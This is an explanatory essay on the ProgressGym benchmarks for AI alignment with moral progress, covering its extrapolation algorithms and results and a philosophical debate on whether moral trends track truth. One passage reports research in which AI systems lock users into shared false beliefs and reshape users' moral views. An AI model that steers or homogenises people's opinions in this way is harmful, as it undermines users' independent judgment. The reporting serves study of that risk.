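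In PG-Follow, an algorithm trains an assistant on answers from the current period's model. The score is the sum of the assistant's similarity to that model in each century, and an assistant that matched the model perfectly every time would score 8.

In PG-Predict, the assistant learns from the same answers but earns more for resembling later centuries. For each century *m*, the formula takes the assistant's best match with that century or any later one, *k*, and adds up the results:

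score = Σₘ max(similarity to century *k*, for all *k* ≥ *m*)

Suppose the assistant's similarities to three centuries, from earliest to latest, are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. If the similarities are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 instead, the last century is the best match every time, and the score is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. The maximum for the whole task is 45.

PG-Coevolve adds the assistant's influence on people. At each step, the team fine-tunes the model representing the public, first on the next century's answers, to imitate ordinary moral change, and then on the assistant's answers. The score, again out of 45, depends on how closely the simulated public comes to resemble later centuries, so an assistant that keeps repeating old views should lower it.

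### From −1 to +3

The simplest algorithm, which Qiu and colleagues call lifelong alignment, retrains the assistant on each century's preferences as they arrive. Their extrapolative algorithms first predict the preferences of one or two centuries later, then train the assistant on those.

Suppose a period model has to choose between two answers, "keeping slaves is acceptable" (−1) and "keeping slaves is wrong" (+1). To extend the sequence of choices, the algorithm assumes that differences of some order are zero. A first difference is the change from one century to the next, a second difference is the change in that change, and so on. If *x*ₙ is the current century's preference, then:

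- setting first differences to zero gives *x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ, which repeats the current preference;
- setting second differences to zero gives *x*ₙ₊₁ = 2*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₋₁, which extends a straight line;
- setting third differences to zero gives *x*ₙ₊₁ = 3*x*ₙ − 3*x*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ₋₂, which extends a quadratic curve.

If the preference moves from −1 to +1, extending the straight line gives 2 × 1 − (−1) = +3. The algorithm treats +3 as a stronger preference for "wrong" and puts three copies of that comparison into the training data. It never uses more than five copies. If the preference stays at −1, the next value is 2 × (−1) − (−1) = −1.

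| Preferences in the last three centuries | Repeat | Straight line | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Straight-line extrapolation never predicts that people will change their minds. Each recorded preference is either −1 or +1, so 2*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₋₁ always has the same sign as *x*ₙ. If support for slavery fell from 90% to 60%, the record could still show −1 both times, and the method would miss the decline. It only gives more weight to questions whose answer has just changed. That extra weight might still be useful if training a model harder to reject slavery also makes it less likely to accept serfdom.

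The quadratic curve can predict a reversal, but not always a sensible one. In the last row, people have rejected slavery for two consecutive centuries, and the curve predicts that they will accept it again.

When every century has accepted a practice, as in the first row, all the differences are zero and every version predicts continued acceptance. If all nine centuries accepted the same wrong treatment of animals, for example, extrapolation of any order would miss the error. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that new moral concepts seem to have been a major force in past progress, and that it is much less clear how a model could learn to produce them from historical data.

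### Two meanings of "order"

The paper describes the order of extrapolation, *M*, in two ways that differ by one. In the procedure, the algorithm sets *M*-th differences to zero, so order 1 repeats the current preference and order 2 extends a straight line. In a theorem in the same appendix, the algorithm fits a polynomial of degree *M* through the last *M* + 1 centuries, so order 1 gives a straight line and order 2 a quadratic curve. The proof treats the two descriptions as equivalent, but a sloping straight line has nonzero first differences.

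The team tested order 1 looking one century ahead and order 2 looking two centuries ahead. If the procedure is right, the order 1 method trains on exactly the same preferences as lifelong alignment, and the order 2 method turns the sequence −1, +1, +1 into +1. Under the theorem, the order 2 method would instead give −5, which is strong support for slavery. Elsewhere the paper treats lifelong alignment as order zero, which fits the theorem better. The published code would show which version the team ran.

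### Results on the prediction task

The team combined each algorithm with two common training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, uses a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers. At each century, training either continued from the previous assistant or restarted from the original model.

| Prediction score out of 45 | RLHF, continued | RLHF, restarted | DPO, continued | DPO, restarted |
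|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Extrapolation, order 1 | 5.1 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Extrapolation, order 2 | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

With RLHF, the best extrapolation result beats the best lifelong result by 29.5 to 23.3. With DPO, the best lifelong result is slightly better than the best extrapolation result, at 31.7 to 31.3, and is the highest score on the prediction task even though the lifelong method makes no predictions.

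The RLHF scores also partly reflect how stable the training was. Repeated training sometimes left a model unable to follow instructions, and any round without usable answers counted as zero, which may explain the 5.1. Both extrapolation methods failed completely with RLHF on PG-Coevolve for this reason, although order 2 with DPO had the best score of all, at 39.0. If the order 1 method did train on the same preferences as lifelong alignment, then instability alone explains the gap between 23.3 and 5.1, and a lead of six points is very weak evidence that one method is better.

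Qiu and colleagues call their results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". They tested only the 8-billion-parameter models and say their period models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Models from more distant centuries generally had less similar worldviews, but their answers about moral foundations stayed similar from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. But the same pattern would appear if Llama's modern values had survived the extra training, and the scores would then be weak evidence about moral change. The team later trained a second set of models to try to capture historical values better.

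### When people and AI learn from each other

A follow-up paper, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), looks more closely at the feedback that PG-Coevolve imitates. It analyses a simple case in which an AI and a group of users all try to estimate the same quantity. The users tell the AI their estimates, and the AI combines them and reports the result. The users treat this result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates, so they count their own opinions twice, and they do so again in the next round.

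Suppose there are *N* − 1 users, the AI gives each user's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. The group settles on a false value when

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The users also grow more and more confident, so new evidence hardly affects them.

The team then simulated this with 100 agents, each played by a small GPT model, who consulted an "authority" based only on the agents' own opinions. The agents began in two camps on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg and held almost the same view after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after new versions were released and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time.

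*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports two pre-registered studies that directly tested whether a model with a set moral outlook can shift users' outlooks, whether the shift lasts for weeks, and whether it affects their views on real policies. As the title indicates, the studies found such an influence. This makes the problem ProgressGym addresses more credible, but doesn't show that extrapolation would solve it.

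### Why should later count as better?

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no assumption about the direction of moral progress. Nobody tells the software that slavery is wrong, but an assistant scores higher on PG-Predict by resembling later centuries, so the measure has a built-in assumption that later values are better.

Suppose English writers became more tolerant of slavery between 1500 and 1700, as colonial plantations spread. An assistant that anticipated this change in 1600 would score higher than one that kept condemning slavery. Abolition would correct the score only because the record happens to continue past 1800.

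Extrapolating moral change means predicting what people in a future era will approve of. Even a perfect forecast for 2150 would be evidence of what is right only if people's approval tends to move towards the truth, and some philosophers think it does.

### The argument from convergence

*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) argues that the history of moral opinion is evidence for moral realism. Huemer points to a long shift towards values that are "liberal" in a broad sense, including the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal everywhere.

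Huemer thinks this moral change looks nothing like random drift, because opinions on many separate issues have moved for centuries in ways that fit a single ethical outlook, and nearly every society has taken part. Genetic evolution is far too slow to explain changes like Americans abandoning legal segregation within a lifetime. "Culture" doesn't explain them either, because the change in culture is what needs explaining. The sciences show a similar pattern, in which societies start with very different beliefs about the Earth or disease and gradually converge on roughly correct ones.

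Huemer assumes that people have some ability to recognise moral truths by reason, that bias and upbringing often overwhelm it, and that some people are less biased than others. The less biased recognise a little more of the moral truth than their neighbours, and the process doesn't require anyone to recognise all of it. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but refused to extend it to atheists. Once his position was normal, later reformers could go further. Huemer adds that reformers tend to win because they reason better and are often influential, for example as writers or professors.

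If this is right, a trend has some moral authority, because the direction in which opinion has moved is a clue to where the truth lies. How strong a clue depends on how likely the trend would have been anyway:

strength of evidence = P(trend | people can recognise moral truths) ÷ P(trend | they can't)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trend had a probability of 0.8 if Huemer's view were true and 0.1 if it were false. The trend would then multiply the odds in favour of his view by 8. If other causes made the trend fairly likely even if his view were false, say 0.6, it would multiply the odds by only 1.3. Huemer's critics mostly try to show that the trend was likely even if his view is false.

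### Selection, power and imitation

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, grants that the trend is real but thinks that selection bias and a Western perspective make it look stronger than it is. The last century also included two world wars and genocide. Letting people at the end of a trend judge it is a further problem, because whichever way values had drifted, the latest generation would probably have found its ancestors' views shocking and its own an improvement. Huemer can answer that drift wouldn't have made opinions on war, slavery and women's right to vote fit together so well.

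Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, describes an earlier trend away from equality. Bands of nomadic hunter-gatherers were fairly egalitarian, at least among men and within the group. After farming began about 10,000 years ago, larger societies with rulers and armies wiped out or absorbed their neighbours, and hierarchy spread. Few people chose it because it seemed just. An observer who extended that trend would have concluded that obeying kings was morally right, but the trend came from competition between groups, which selected for military strength and has no obvious connection with moral truth.

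Cofnas attributes the later liberal trend to self-interest and empathy. Most people dislike being bullied, so majorities demand better treatment when they have enough power to get it. One group's success then encourages others. The American colonists wanted equality for themselves but not for the people they enslaved, which suggests that they were pursuing their own interests. As societies become richer and safer, people also grow less used to violence and more inclined to sympathise with one another. This explanation doesn't require anyone to detect moral facts, though Cofnas accepts that it doesn't disprove moral realism.

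Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that this explanation has a gap. The explanation may be wrong to assume that self-interest has nothing to do with moral truth. Some philosophers think that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably object to it. On that view, a revolt by enslaved people is both a struggle for power and evidence about whether slavery is wrong, because it shows how strongly they object.

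Convergence among many countries is weaker evidence if they imitated one another. Hopster notes that societies have pushed one another in the same direction by example, negotiation and force. Huemer charts the abolition of slavery in 49 countries, but if most of them followed a few others, they made far fewer than 49 independent judgments. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes an extreme case, in which people all agree because they have been listening to one another.

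Huemer could reply that countries also copied their astronomy from one another, and that copying a reliable source is a good way to learn. This seems correct, but the argument then depends on how reliable the first reformers were, and the number of countries that followed them adds little support.

Imitation explains why societies moved together but not why they moved in a liberal direction. Hopster explains the direction by shared circumstances. Many societies became richer, industrialised and traded more, so they faced similar problems and found similar solutions. People had questioned the morality of slavery well before abolitionism gained momentum, and historical research that Hopster cites suggests abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative.

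If circumstances drove the trend, a change in circumstances could reverse it. Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, call inclusive morality a "luxury good". It spreads and lasts only where people have escaped harsh conditions, they argue, and can erode if those conditions return. They add that the recent path towards greater inclusion isn't inevitable and perhaps not even probable. A curve fitted to nine centuries of preferences contains no information about food supplies, epidemics or wars, so it can't account for changes in these conditions.

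### Judging how a change came about

Buchanan and Powell believe in moral progress, but they object to defining it as closer agreement with the norms people now think valid. People have often been wrong about morality, and there is no reason to think the present generation has stopped making mistakes. This holds even if moral realism is true, since moral facts could exist without anyone having found them all. The same objection applies to a score that uses the twenty-first century as its final reference point.

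Buchanan and Powell suggest looking at the conditions in which people form their moral judgments. Judgments about progress are more reliable when people have good information, hear from those whom earlier debates excluded, know what the alternatives are and guard against predictable biases. Severe inequality makes them less reliable. They repeat an example from Alexis de Tocqueville, who quoted a letter by an aristocratic woman in pre-Revolutionary France. She writes to her daughter as a loving grandmother, then mentions with approval that the authorities have tortured one tax protester to death and hanged thirteen others, all of them her neighbours.

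Inequality can also produce false evidence that seems to justify it. If a society keeps women out of schools, few women will have the chance to show what they could learn, and men may take this as proof that schooling would be wasted on women. A model trained on that society's books would be trained on the same false evidence.

The cause of a change therefore matters as much as its direction. Suppose one society turns against a practice after hearing from its victims, and another does so after a conqueror silences everyone who defends it. In both cases, ProgressGym would record −1 followed by +1, and the straight line would continue to +3. A better method would give the first change more weight, but it would need data on who took part in the debate and what they learned. Hopster, who doesn't believe in mind-independent moral truths, also thinks the range of people in a debate helps predict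 moral change, so this information would be useful even for forecasting.

Better weights still wouldn't reveal an error that every century shared. Finding one requires comparing moral judgments with one another. Hopster borrows an example from the philosopher Victor Kumar about a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat. If a friend asks what the difference is and the dog owner can't find one, consistency requires changing one of the two judgments, even if no previous century objected to eating meat. But consistency alone doesn't determine which judgment should change, and the dog owner could decide to tolerate dog fighting. Huemer points out that deciding whether a difference between two cases matters is also a moral judgment.

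Qiu and colleagues mention AI systems that help with moral philosophy as another route to progress, partly because reasoning could produce concepts that no trend contains. To try this, an experimenter could ask a model trained only on text up to 1930 to find practices that its period accepted but that conflicted with the period's own principles, as in Harman's example of a society where everyone approves of slavery although the society's principles rule it out. The experimenter could then check which of these conflicts later generations also noticed. A match wouldn't prove the model right, since later generations can be wrong too. But if the model condemned a practice that all its texts approved of, it could not have reached that verdict by extending a trend in approval.
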